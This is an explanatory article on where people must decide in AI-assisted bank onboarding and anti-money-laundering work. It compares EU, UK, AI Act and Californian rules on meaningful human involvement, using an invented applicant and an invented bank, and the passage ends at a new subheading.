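# Human decision points in AI-assisted regulated work: who decides before an output reaches the customer, and how to prove it

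## What is a human decision point?

A human decision point is the step in a process at which a named person can accept, change or refuse an outcome before it takes effect. These points matter most in regulated work, where banks, insurers and health providers use AI to sort cases and draft messages, but the law or the firm's own policy keeps some decisions for people. For example, a bank may let software read an applicant's passport but still need a person to make any decision to reject the applicant.

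Financial crime compliance offers some of the clearest examples, and it has its own vocabulary. Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and many other firms to prevent, look for and report it. Part of that duty is "know your customer" (KYC), which means establishing who a customer is and what risk that customer poses. Customer due diligence is the set of checks the law requires for this purpose, both at the start of the relationship and throughout it.

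Once an account is open, monitoring software checks its payments and flags unusual ones for examination, and each flagged case is called an alert. Screening systems also raise alerts, for example when an applicant's name resembles one on a sanctions list. Many alerts have an innocent explanation, such as a large payment from the sale of a car. If the firm suspects a crime, it sends the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report, which the customer must not learn about.

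### One application from start to finish

Take an invented applicant, Maria Santos, who imports furniture and wants a business account. Her bank uses AI at every stage.

| Step | What the AI prepares | What changes for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read | Her name, birth date and address, copied from her passport and company papers | Nothing, unless the system rejects a scan and she has to send another |
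| Names screened | A possible match with a person on a sanctions list, and a score for how close it is | Her application waits while the alert is open |
| Risk scored | A "high" rating, based on her trade, her suppliers' countries and her expected turnover | The bank asks for more papers, such as proof of where her money comes from |
| Summary drafted | One page for the bank's analyst, ending with advice to refuse | Nothing yet |
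| Account opened or refused | A decision form with "refuse" already filled in | She gets an account or she does not |
| Letter sent | A draft that explains the outcome | She learns the outcome and acts on what the letter tells her |

Reading, screening, scoring and summarising are pre-checking tasks, which prepare a decision. A final decision settles the outcome for the customer or triggers a legal duty. Refusing the account is a final decision, and so is concluding that a payment is suspicious, because the bank must then report it. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a person takes a final decision or releases a draft, so the refusal and the letter can each have their own sign-off.

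*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides the process more finely, into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In Maria's case, the match score is the prediction, the advice to refuse is the recommendation, the analyst's choice is the decision, and closing her file and posting the letter are the execution. The division is useful because a bank can leave the decision with the analyst and automate the other three steps.

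One application can need more than one decision point. The risk rating helps the analyst decide, but because of it, Maria also has to look for old bank statements before any analyst has opened her file. The European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024), a provision of an AML regulation that applies from July 2027, covers this step too by requiring "meaningful human intervention" when a firm raises or lowers the extent of its due diligence, as well as when it accepts or refuses a customer. A bank that places its only reviewer at the end may therefore have missed a decision point.

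The summary, by contrast, has no effect on Maria when the AI writes it, but it may be all the analyst reads. Suppose it mentions that her name matches one on the sanctions list but omits that the listed person is thirty years older. An analyst who finds the summary sensible and clicks "refuse" has judged only the summary, not Maria's case. This is nominal sign-off, which means approval in the name of a person who has not judged the case. It is hard to spot from outside because a log entry with only a name, a time and the word "refused" looks the same whether the analyst spent an hour on the file or four seconds.

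### Four conditions for a real decision

What would the analyst need in order to decide Maria's case herself? A step in a process is a real decision point when four conditions hold:

1. The person acts before the outcome takes effect.
2. The person has the evidence.
3. The person has the time and the competence to weigh it.
4. The person can choose otherwise without penalty.

The list owes much to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to explain when a person supervising an AI system can reduce its risks. Its answer also has four parts: the person needs causal power (an available action that makes a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to pick that action), self-control (the ability to choose the action and carry it through) and fitting intentions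 (wanting to do the job properly). The argument is conceptual and the paper does not test it by experiment, but it is useful to a bank because each part can fail separately.

If a person gets involved too late, meeting the other conditions does not make up for it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, is revising its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Under the draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must be involved before the firm applies the decision, while the recommendation can still change. If software freezes an account on Saturday night and an analyst confirms the freeze on Monday morning, the customer has already gone through Sunday without money. However carefully the analyst works, she is reviewing a decision the software made. In the ICO's view, helping to design the software does not count either, since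 that happens long before anyone knows about the particular case.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person may be unsure, or even ignorant, about parts of the case, as long as she knows enough to do what the role requires. For Maria's file, the analyst would need the passport, the sanctions entry itself, Maria's own answers, and some idea of how often the screening tool raises false matches. The AI's summary can guide the analyst to this evidence but can't replace it, because she couldn't notice omissions from the summary alone.

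A reviewer needs both time and competence, since a skilled analyst with ten seconds is in much the same position as an unskilled one with an hour. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because, they argue, it only makes the other conditions easier to meet. A bank has reason to keep it in, because hiring and training are among the few things here that it controls directly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student test answers across two exercises, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. These were small qualitative workshops about marking, not banking, but the same calculation of time per item applies to any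 review queue.

The last condition concerns overrides, where a reviewer departs from the AI's recommendation. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) is a law firm's summary of a report on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It says the people in charge should have the authority to act independently and no fear of repercussions. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) had already noted that reviewers must be confident that an override will not be held against them.

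Extra work can penalize a reviewer for overriding a recommendation, just as a reprimand can. For example, accepting the recommendation may take one click while overriding it requires a written report. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who doubt they could justify an override well may let the output stand when they know a report will follow. They also think that having to explain oneself can make people more attentive, so removing the report requirement is not an obviously good solution. A burdensome option is still better than what they call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to have an effect, such as pressing a disconnected stop button. A bank would have a pseudo-option if an analyst could click "accept customer" but the system then sent the file back for refusal based on the same score.

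The four conditions do not cover motive, which Sterz and colleagues include, so meeting them makes a real decision possible but does not guarantee one. An account manager whose bonus depends on new accounts could have the evidence, the time, the skill and a free choice, and still approve a customer she ought to refuse.

They also do not remove automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss what it leaves out. Sterz and colleagues note that this is most likely when the system works well. If the AI has been right for months, a busy person can rationally turn her attention elsewhere, and she may then not be watching when it goes wrong. How strong the effect is depends on the task and on how the firm has set up the review.

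### An invented bank

A made-up example shows what these definitions mean at scale. A bank's systems raise 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500 are truly suspicious, meaning that a careful investigator with all the evidence would report them. The AI closes 7,000 alerts by itself. It sends the other 3,000, each with a recommendation, to reviewers, the people who examine AI-prepared material at a decision point. These figures keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how real banks perform.

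Across all the alerts, one in 20 is suspicious. If the AI sorts perfectly, all 500 suspicious alerts land among the 3,000 that reviewers open, and one in six of those is suspicious. So even in the best case, five out of six alerts that a reviewer opens are innocent, and "close" is usually the right answer. Under these conditions, reviewers quickly get into the habit of agreeing with the AI.

These figures do not show how many of the 500 suspicious alerts are among the 7,000 that the AI closed, and in practice the bank would not know either. But even if the AI were wrong about only 1% of its closures, it would have closed 70 suspicious alerts, or 14% of that month's total.

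### Who checks what, and when

This bank could truthfully say that it has a "human in the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase is too vague to reassure anybody, and that firms can use it to make a system look safer than it is. A related phrase, "human on the loop", usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to. The paper suggests asking more concrete questions about a system, such as whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or waits until somebody tells it to act.

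That question separates approval of each case from monitoring. Under case approval, an alert waits until a reviewer acts on it, even if she is away. The invented bank handles its 3,000 passed alerts this way. Under monitoring with power to stop, the AI goes on closing alerts while a supervisor watches the totals and can switch it off. She might notice closures jump from 7,000 to 9,000, but she would not notice one wrongly closed alert among thousands. A step the bank calls "approval" is still monitoring if the recommendation takes effect whenever no reviewer objects within 24 hours.

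Checking samples afterwards serves a different purpose, which is to estimate how often the AI is wrong. Suppose again that 70 of the 7,000 closures are mistakes, and that each month an investigator at the bank re-examines 100 closures chosen at random. She will find one mistake on average, and none in about 37% of months. A larger sample would give a better estimate of the error rate, but no person would have judged the closures outside it. For this reason the ICO does not accept ad hoc spot checks as meaningful human involvement in decisions that significantly affect people. If a bank automated refusals like Maria's and checked a few of them each month, no person would be deciding the rest.

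Review on a customer's request starts later still, after the outcome has reached the customer and only if she objects. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) covers it among the safeguards for automated decisions, under human intervention and the right to contest. It could help Maria a lot, because she knows the bank has refused her and can point out that she is thirty years younger than the person on the list. It does little about the 7,000 closed alerts, because a launderer whose alert the AI has closed won't object. Customers can't use it against suspicious activity reports either, because the European Union's Article 76 exempts those reports from the customer's right to an explanation and a challenge.

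A firm can use all of these together, and which ones it needs at each step depends on the harm a mistake there would do. The EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, asks for formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches for lower risks. Maria's bank might therefore check a sample of the AI's passport readings, where an error usually means a second scan, and have an analyst approve every refusal before the letter goes out.

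## When does the law require a person to decide?

Where Maria lives and which data her bank uses determine whether a person must decide on her refusal. General laws usually restrict decisions that software makes alone and seldom order a firm to have a person decide. The restriction does not apply if the firm places a person at a real decision point before the outcome. Under most of these laws, a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement. Some American health insurance laws instead allow only a clinician to issue a refusal, whatever the software recommends.

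The table compares the main tests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, and the United Kingdom has its own version, the UK GDPR. The AI Act is an EU law that regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do.

| Law | Trigger | What the person must be able to do | When the person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone takes a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Consider all the relevant data and change the decision | Before the effect, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, on request |
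| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same kind of decision | Understand the system, weigh the relevant data and alter the decision | Usually on request; before the effect where the law still bars automation |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | A firm uses a high-risk system | Understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it | While the system runs, with no general duty to approve each case |
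| AI Act, Article 14(5) | A remote biometric system identifies somebody | Verify the match separately from a second person, who does the same | Before anyone acts on the match |
| California's automated decision rules | Software replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision | Before the effect, if the firm wants to stay outside the rules; otherwise when the customer opts out or appeals |
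| California's SB 1120 | A health insurer denies, delays or changes care as not medically necessary | Evaluate the clinical issue in the patient's own case | Always before the effect |

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" (quoted in the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*). It applies when the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. European regulators read this right as a prohibition, which binds the firm even if nobody objects. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that the EU's Court of Justice endorsed this reading in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

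The article allows three exceptions. A firm may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article sets stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records.

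The article protects people, not companies, so suppose Maria applies in her own name. If none of the exceptions fits, an analyst must decide before the bank refuses her. If the contract exception fits, the software may refuse her at once, and the bank must involve a person only if she asks.

Article 22 does not define human involvement. The *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), from European data protection authorities, warn that a firm cannot avoid the article by fabricating a human role. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's output without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

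A bank can fail this test by dividing the two qualities between people. A junior analyst may understand Maria's file but need a manager's permission to depart from the score. The manager can give that permission but hasn't read the file. Neither meets the standard unless they discuss the case.

The law may therefore treat decisions with only nominal sign-off as solely automated. According to Data Protection Report's account of the ICO's early thinking, this may happen where reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs. The bank would then have taken hundreds of automated decisions without an exception to justify them or any of the safeguards. Frequent agreement alone does not prove that the decisions were solely automated, because most alerts in the invented bank are innocent, and reviewers who examined every file carefully would still agree with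 most recommendations to close. But the bank would have difficulty showing that they had examined the files.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's version, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. This would turn a right into a conditional permission. The larger practical change is that the contract exception would apply even if the firm could have taken the decision by other means.

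That addition matters because, under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, and a human decision often would. A bank that employs analysts would therefore struggle to show that it needed software to refuse Maria. Under the Commission's wording, the analysts' availability would no longer count against the bank.

The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change in its first draft but later restored it in a milder form. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a commentary by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in March. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, describes a compromise that keeps "the prohibition with limited exemptions" and moves the point about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation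 but does not bind like an article. The Council of the EU (2026) kept that arrangement in its text of 21 May. Barczentewicz, who favours looser data rules, regrets that the Commission's most useful clarification survived only in the recital.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). That was five months after the May draft, so the wording on Article 22 may have changed again. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions adopt a final text.

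Even the Commission's version would keep the word "solely". It would let a firm lawfully automate more decisions, but an automated decision would still count as automated if a rushed analyst clicked "refuse".

### The United Kingdom's new rules

The UK has already gone further. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The ICO described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

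A British bank may therefore often let software refuse an applicant without first finding an exception. But it must tell her about the decision, let her make representations, have a person intervene if she asks, and let her contest the outcome. Slaughter and May, another law firm, points out that under the ICO's draft guidance, repeating the privacy notice does not count as telling her about the decision. The bank would need to tell Maria which aspects of her case influenced the refusal, such as the name match.

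In two situations the bank still can't leave the decision to software:

- **Sensitive data.** If the decision rests even partly on special category data, such as health information, the ICO draft allows automation only with the person's explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides the reason and a recognised condition of substantial public interest also applies. A life insurer that scores medical histories would have to meet one of these conditions or have a person decide.
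- **Recognised legitimate interests.** These are purposes that the legislation has approved in advance as lawful reasons to use personal data, without the usual balancing against people's interests. A firm relying on one cannot take solely automated significant decisions.

Financial crime teams could easily overlook the second restriction, because preventing and detecting crime is one of the approved purposes. A bank might choose that basis for its fraud checks to avoid the balancing exercise. A person would then have to take any decision with a significant effect that follows from those checks, such as closing an account.

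The new articles also put the standard for human involvement into legislation. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, the firm must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The ICO says profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. Meaningful involvement is therefore harder to achieve with a risk score built from hundreds of variables than with a two-line rule.

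#### The ICO's criteria

The ICO published its draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. It lists five things that the person involved should do or have:

1. Assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome.
2. Have the ability to influence the outcome.
3. Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
4. Have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
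5. Take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks don't meet them. Slaughter and May think the list puts more weight on the reviewer's capacity than the earlier guidance did. The fourth criterion may be the most expensive for Maria's bank to meet. Analysts who know sanctions law well may still not know why the screening tool scored a match 87 instead of 60, or which kinds of names it handles badly.

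The ICO's definition of a decision helps explain why it does not count designing a system as human involvement. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept and its software applies that rule, the ICO regards the decision as the shop's, because the software has not evaluated anything about the customer. But when a lettings platform analyses someone's rental history and behaviour to determine whether they may rent a property, the system is making a decision, and its designers' earlier choices do not count as human involvement in it.

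Many banking rules lie between these examples. "Refuse applicants who supply no identity document" looks like the card rule. "Refuse applicants with a match score above 90" depends on an evaluation of the applicant, so on the ICO's reasoning it should count as the system's decision, even though it also sounds like a rule that a person set. Having a person type Maria's details into the system would not change this, since the ICO does not treat entering data as meaningful involvement either.

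In one of the draft's examples, an attendance system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. It counts the decision as automated in another example, where a bank's system sets credit limits in real time and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges it.

#### Favourable decisions count too

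A decision can be significant under the UK GDPR even if it benefits the person. The ICO's examples include approving access to a public benefit as well as refusing it. A private firm that reviews its refusals but automates its approvals must therefore give the applicants it approves the safeguards for significant automated decisions. The rules for police and other law enforcement bodies, in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, have almost the same structure but cover only "adverse" effects.

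The law enforcement sections also cover cases where telling the person affected about a decision would damage an investigation. The authority may withhold the usual safeguards if it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The case therefore gets human review even though the person affected does not know about the decision and cannot request one. These sections do not apply to banks, which face a similar problem with customers they suspect of money laundering.

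#### How settled is the guidance?

The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in June the ICO still presented the guidance as a draft. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026) explains that regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare this code, which the firm expected later in the year. Ministers can also change the standard, because Article 22D lets them specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful human involvement. A bank can reasonably plan around the five criteria now, but its system should be easy to adapt if their wording changes.

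It is also unclear how many British decisions the rules cover. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 75% of UK financial firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making. Only 2% of the applications were fully autonomous, so most of that 55% must have kept a person somewhere in the process. These figures do not measure whether those people were meaningfully involved.

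The ICO's publications differ on whether people are meaningfully involved when a system is called "decision support". In its impact assessment, the ICO notes that many organisations use this label, and infers that real automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. But according to Inside Privacy's summary of the ICO's recruitment report, published alongside the draft guidance, the ICO heard from more than 30 employers and found that tools described as decision support often had no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily and none of this concerns bank accounts, but it is direct evidence that a firm's label for a system can be wrong.

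### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system and the people around it more than the individual decision. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the firm using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

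Neither article generally requires a person to approve each case. A bank might satisfy them with a supervisor who monitors a credit-scoring system and steps in when something looks wrong, if that level of oversight suits the risks. But any refusal the supervisor didn't examine would still be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The bank has to comply with both laws, and an audit against only the AI Act could miss that no person took part in those decisions.

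#### Which systems are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Those most relevant to regulated firms include:

- assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud;
- assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance;
- deciding whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care;
- recruiting, evaluating and dismissing workers;
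- certain uses of biometric data, such as identifying people remotely by their faces.

The list does not name AML monitoring or customer due diligence. A bank's score for how likely Maria is to repay a loan would be high-risk, but that alone would not make the same bank's score for how likely she is to launder money high-risk. The Act's section on credit also excludes fraud detection. Financial crime teams should therefore not assume that Articles 14 and 26(2) cover their tools, though other laws may require a person at the same step.

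The law also exempts some systems that perform only preparatory tasks for a listed use, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Had Maria applied for credit, a summary tool could have qualified for the exemption if it only sorted her documents, but not if it rated her.

#### Verification by two people

Article 14(5) is the closest the Act comes to requiring a sign-off. When a remote biometric identification system matches someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for some police, border and asylum uses.

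The rule would seldom affect a normal account application. When Maria photographs herself so that the bank can compare her face with her passport, the system only checks that she is who she claims to be, and the Act excludes such verification from its high-risk biometric category. But if a bank used cameras to compare everyone entering a branch with a gallery of known fraudsters, and other laws allowed the cameras, two people would have to confirm a match separately before staff turned a visitor away. Separate checks matter because a reviewer who sees a colleague's "yes" before looking at the photographs can easily copy it.

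#### When the duties start

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, as Barczentewicz reports, and moved the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of that part to 29 June 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* links the delay to late technical standards, guidance and national authorities. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so lenders have no similar grace period for credit refusals that software makes alone.

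### California's definition of human involvement

The rules that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 set three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyse that output together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If she meets all three, the technology has not replaced human decision-making, and the rules for automated decisions do not apply to it.

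Earlier drafts would also have covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for instance by producing a score that the reviewer used as a key factor. The final rules exclude that case if the reviewer carries out the required review. This gives firms a strong incentive to have a person review the output before the decision, and an equally strong incentive to describe a nominal review as a real one.

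A business can still choose to automate. From January 2027, a business that uses the technology for a significant decision must give notice beforehand, explain the technology's use on request and generally let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out in some circumstances, for example if it lets people appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. A human may therefore review a customer's case only after a refusal, as in the UK.

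Significant decisions include providing or denying loans and deposit accounts, but California's privacy law exempts personal information that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy, already covers. That exemption applies to much of what a bank holds about its retail customers. The Californian test may therefore be more useful to many banks as a compact design standard than as a direct legal duty.

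### Laws that reserve refusals to a clinician

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, limits how health insurers use AI in utilization review, the process of examining whether a patient needs a treatment before paying for it. Insurers may use AI in this process, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that determination after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

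The law's explicit ban on software covers only outcomes that go against the patient. If a surgeon requests a knee operation and the software finds that the request meets the insurer's criteria, the insurer can approve it quickly, but the software cannot issue a refusal if it finds that the request does not meet them. One sentence of the law could be read to reserve every determination of medical necessity, including approvals, to a clinician, but that sentence refers back to an older provision about denials and modifications.

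The strongest reason for treating approvals and refusals differently is that a clinician has already judged the request. If a surgeon has examined the patient and recommended an operation, an automated approval follows that opinion, while an automated refusal overrules it without any other professional having looked at the case. The insurer also saves money on each refusal, at least at first, so it has less reason to look for mistaken refusals.

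The arrangement also saves work. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, the software approves 900, and each human review takes ten minutes. Clinicians then spend about 17 hours on the remaining 100 requests, instead of 167 hours on all of them. However, some of the 900 approvals may be for care that the patient doesn't need, and unnecessary surgery can also do harm.

State laws differ on how much software may contribute to a refusal. California's SB 1120 does not expressly bar software from recommending a refusal, provided that the clinician considers the required information and makes the determination. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgment and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas is stricter and bars an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly",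 though it allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection. An insurer that pre-fills "deny" on a form for its doctors would face more legal risk in Texas than in California.

A bank could apply the same asymmetry to account applications and have a person decide every refusal. This would protect Maria, but the justification is weaker than in medicine because no trained professional has vouched for an applicant before the bank's software approves her. The approach fits monitoring even less well. When an AI closes an alert, the outcome favours the customer, but if she is laundering money, the mistake harms other people. In the invented bank, having people decide only adverse outcomes would leave all 7,000 automatic closures unreviewed.

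## Which KYC and AML steps need a person's sign-off?

The main rule for banks in the EU is Article 76 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from 10 July 2027. The Regulation binds firms directly, whereas their AML duties previously came from a directive that member states had applied in different ways.

Article 76(5) lets firms take decisions through automated processes or AI systems, but only if the systems use data that the firm obtained under the Regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. It also requires meaningful human intervention "to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of any decision to:

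- enter into or maintain a business relationship, or refuse to do so;
- carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, such as a one-off transfer for someone who has no account;
- increase or decrease the extent of customer due diligence.

This list does not include closing an alert, reporting a suspicion, or stopping a single payment by an existing customer. Other rules cover those steps, and some of them do not require a person.

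| Step | What AI may prepare | Who decides | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Data from the passport, a comparison of face and photograph | Software may pass a customer to the next step; a person decides if a failed check would end the application | Article 76(5) |
| Name and sanctions screening | Possible matches and scores | A person, before a match leads to refusal; no express rule for discarding a false match | Article 76(5) |
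| Risk rating | A proposed rating and the reasons for it | A person, if the rating changes the extent of due diligence | Articles 18 and 76(5) |
| Onboarding | A summary and a recommendation | A person, for acceptances and refusals; senior management for some customers | Articles 42 and 76(5) |
| Alert handling | A ranking, an explanation, a proposal to close | The firm may let software close alerts that show no sign of risk | Article 26 and AMLA's draft guidelines |
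| Investigation | A timeline, linked accounts, relevant evidence | An investigator, usually under the firm's own policy | Article 69, which requires firms to report suspicions |
| Suspicious activity report | A draft report | The firm, through its compliance officer; in the UK, the nominated officer | Article 69; the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act |
| Account closure | The reasons for closing | A person | Articles 21 and 76(5) |

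Article 76 does not define "meaningful human intervention". The data protection tests of authority, competence and access to the evidence are the obvious guide until a court or regulator says otherwise.

### Identity checks and screening

When software reads an applicant's passport and compares their face with the photograph, a pass only moves the application forward, and a failure does little harm if the applicant can take another picture. But if the system ends the application after three failed scans, it has refused a customer, so a person should decide before that happens.

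The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has written more detailed standards for these checks. The National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements* (2026) reports that AMLA announced the standards on 1 October 2026. They specify what information firms must collect and verify, how firms may verify it remotely, and how they should screen for politically exposed persons (people with prominent public functions, their families and close associates). Mondaq's *AMLA Finalises Three Sets Of Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) reports that the European Commission still has to approve the standards, and that they will apply six months after they enter into force.

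When there is a sanctions match, the analyst only has to determine whether Maria is the person on the list. If she is, the bank has to follow the sanctions, whatever the analyst thinks of her furniture business. If the software rules her out, it can discard the match without any visible effect on her. Article 76(5) does not mention this step, but it covers the later decision to accept her. The analyst who accepts Maria should therefore be able to see that the tool found a match and why it was discarded.

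She also needs to know that the tool was working. *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey’s financial services sector* (2026), from the JFSC, the financial regulator in Jersey, which is outside the EU, describes a firm whose external AI service for reading onboarding documents fails. Red flags stop appearing, but the firm continues to take on customers. To an analyst, a file with no red flags may look the same whether the tool found nothing or never ran. The regulator suggests that firms pause, limit or manually review onboarding during an outage.

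### Risk ratings and outside suppliers

Article 76(5) applies to a risk rating when the rating changes how much due diligence the bank does. If Maria's score rises from 62 to 65 and the bank's checks stay the same, no person has to intervene. If it rises from 69 to 71 and crosses the bank's threshold for "high" risk, the bank will ask for more documents, so a person has to intervene. A person also has to intervene if her score falls and the bank decides to check her less. Customers rarely complain about fewer checks, so the bank is less likely to hear about checks it reduced by mistake.

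This could create a lot of work for a bank that recalculates scores every day. If the bank has a million customers and 0.5% of their scores cross a threshold each month, staff would have 5,000 decisions to make, which would take about 830 hours at ten minutes each. The bank could reduce that number by acting only when a score stays across the threshold for several weeks, but it would then respond more slowly to a real change in risk.

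Many banks buy their scores from a supplier. Article 18 of the Regulation allows outsourcing in general and keeps the firm fully liable for the outsourced work, but it bars firms from outsourcing some tasks altogether. These include:

- deciding on a customer's risk profile;
- deciding to enter into a business relationship or carry out an occasional transaction;
- approving the criteria for detecting suspicious or unusual transactions;
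- reporting suspicions to the authorities, unless another regulated firm in the same group and the same member state does it.

A supplier can still calculate Maria's score. But if the bank's system turns that score into a rating automatically, and nobody at the bank understands how the supplier produced it, the bank will struggle to show that it made the decision itself. The bank also has to approve the detection criteria, and that approval can affect more customers than any single sign-off. For example, raising an alert threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 might remove thousands of cases from the analysts' queue.

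### Can a bank still open accounts instantly?

Many online banks open an account within minutes, with software doing all the checks. Under the GDPR, this can be lawful if the contract exception applies. Article 76(5) sets a separate condition for decisions under AML law. It has no exception for low-risk customers or for decisions in the customer's favour.

The timing is somewhat unclear, because the rule requires the decision to be "subject to" meaningful human intervention but doesn't explicitly require the intervention to come first. A bank that opened the account at once and had a person review it the next day would have a weak defense, because the intervention is supposed to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, and a launderer may have moved money through the account by then. Checking only a sample of new accounts would be even harder to defend, since the rule applies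 to "any decision" on the list.

A cautious bank would therefore have a person decide before the account opens. If it receives 2,000 applications a day and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take 167 hours, which would fill the working day of about 24 analysts. At 30 seconds each, three analysts could do it, but they would have little time to examine anything, and their sign-off could easily become a formality.

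As a compromise, a bank could open the account but block payments until a person has reviewed it. This would limit the harm from wrongly accepting a customer. Article 23 of the Regulation already allows banks to open accounts before they finish verifying a customer, as long as no transactions take place in the meantime. The compromise might not satisfy Article 76(5), though, because opening even a blocked account could count as entering into a business relationship.

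#### Jersey's onboarding example

Jersey's regulator takes a more flexible approach. In one of the JFSC's scenarios, a firm uses AI to review onboarding documents and identify missing information, unusual documents and possible red flags. The regulator says this may be appropriate if the firm:

- approves the use through its normal governance process and records the tool in a register;
- tests the tool against known red-flag cases;
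- keeps sanctions lists and other reference data up to date;
- sends higher-risk cases to a suitably skilled person;
- records the main inputs, the outputs and any human overrides;
- has a fallback in case an outside service fails;
- keeps a competent person responsible for high-impact or unusual cases.

Under the Jersey guidance, the firm remains responsible for the final onboarding decision, but only higher-risk and unusual cases are reserved for a skilled person. A firm could read this as permission to let software accept ordinary customers. A process that meets the Jersey conditions could still breach Article 76(5) if the firm used it in the EU. The guidance creates no new legal duties, so firms in Jersey must still check their existing obligations.

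#### When an analyst is too junior

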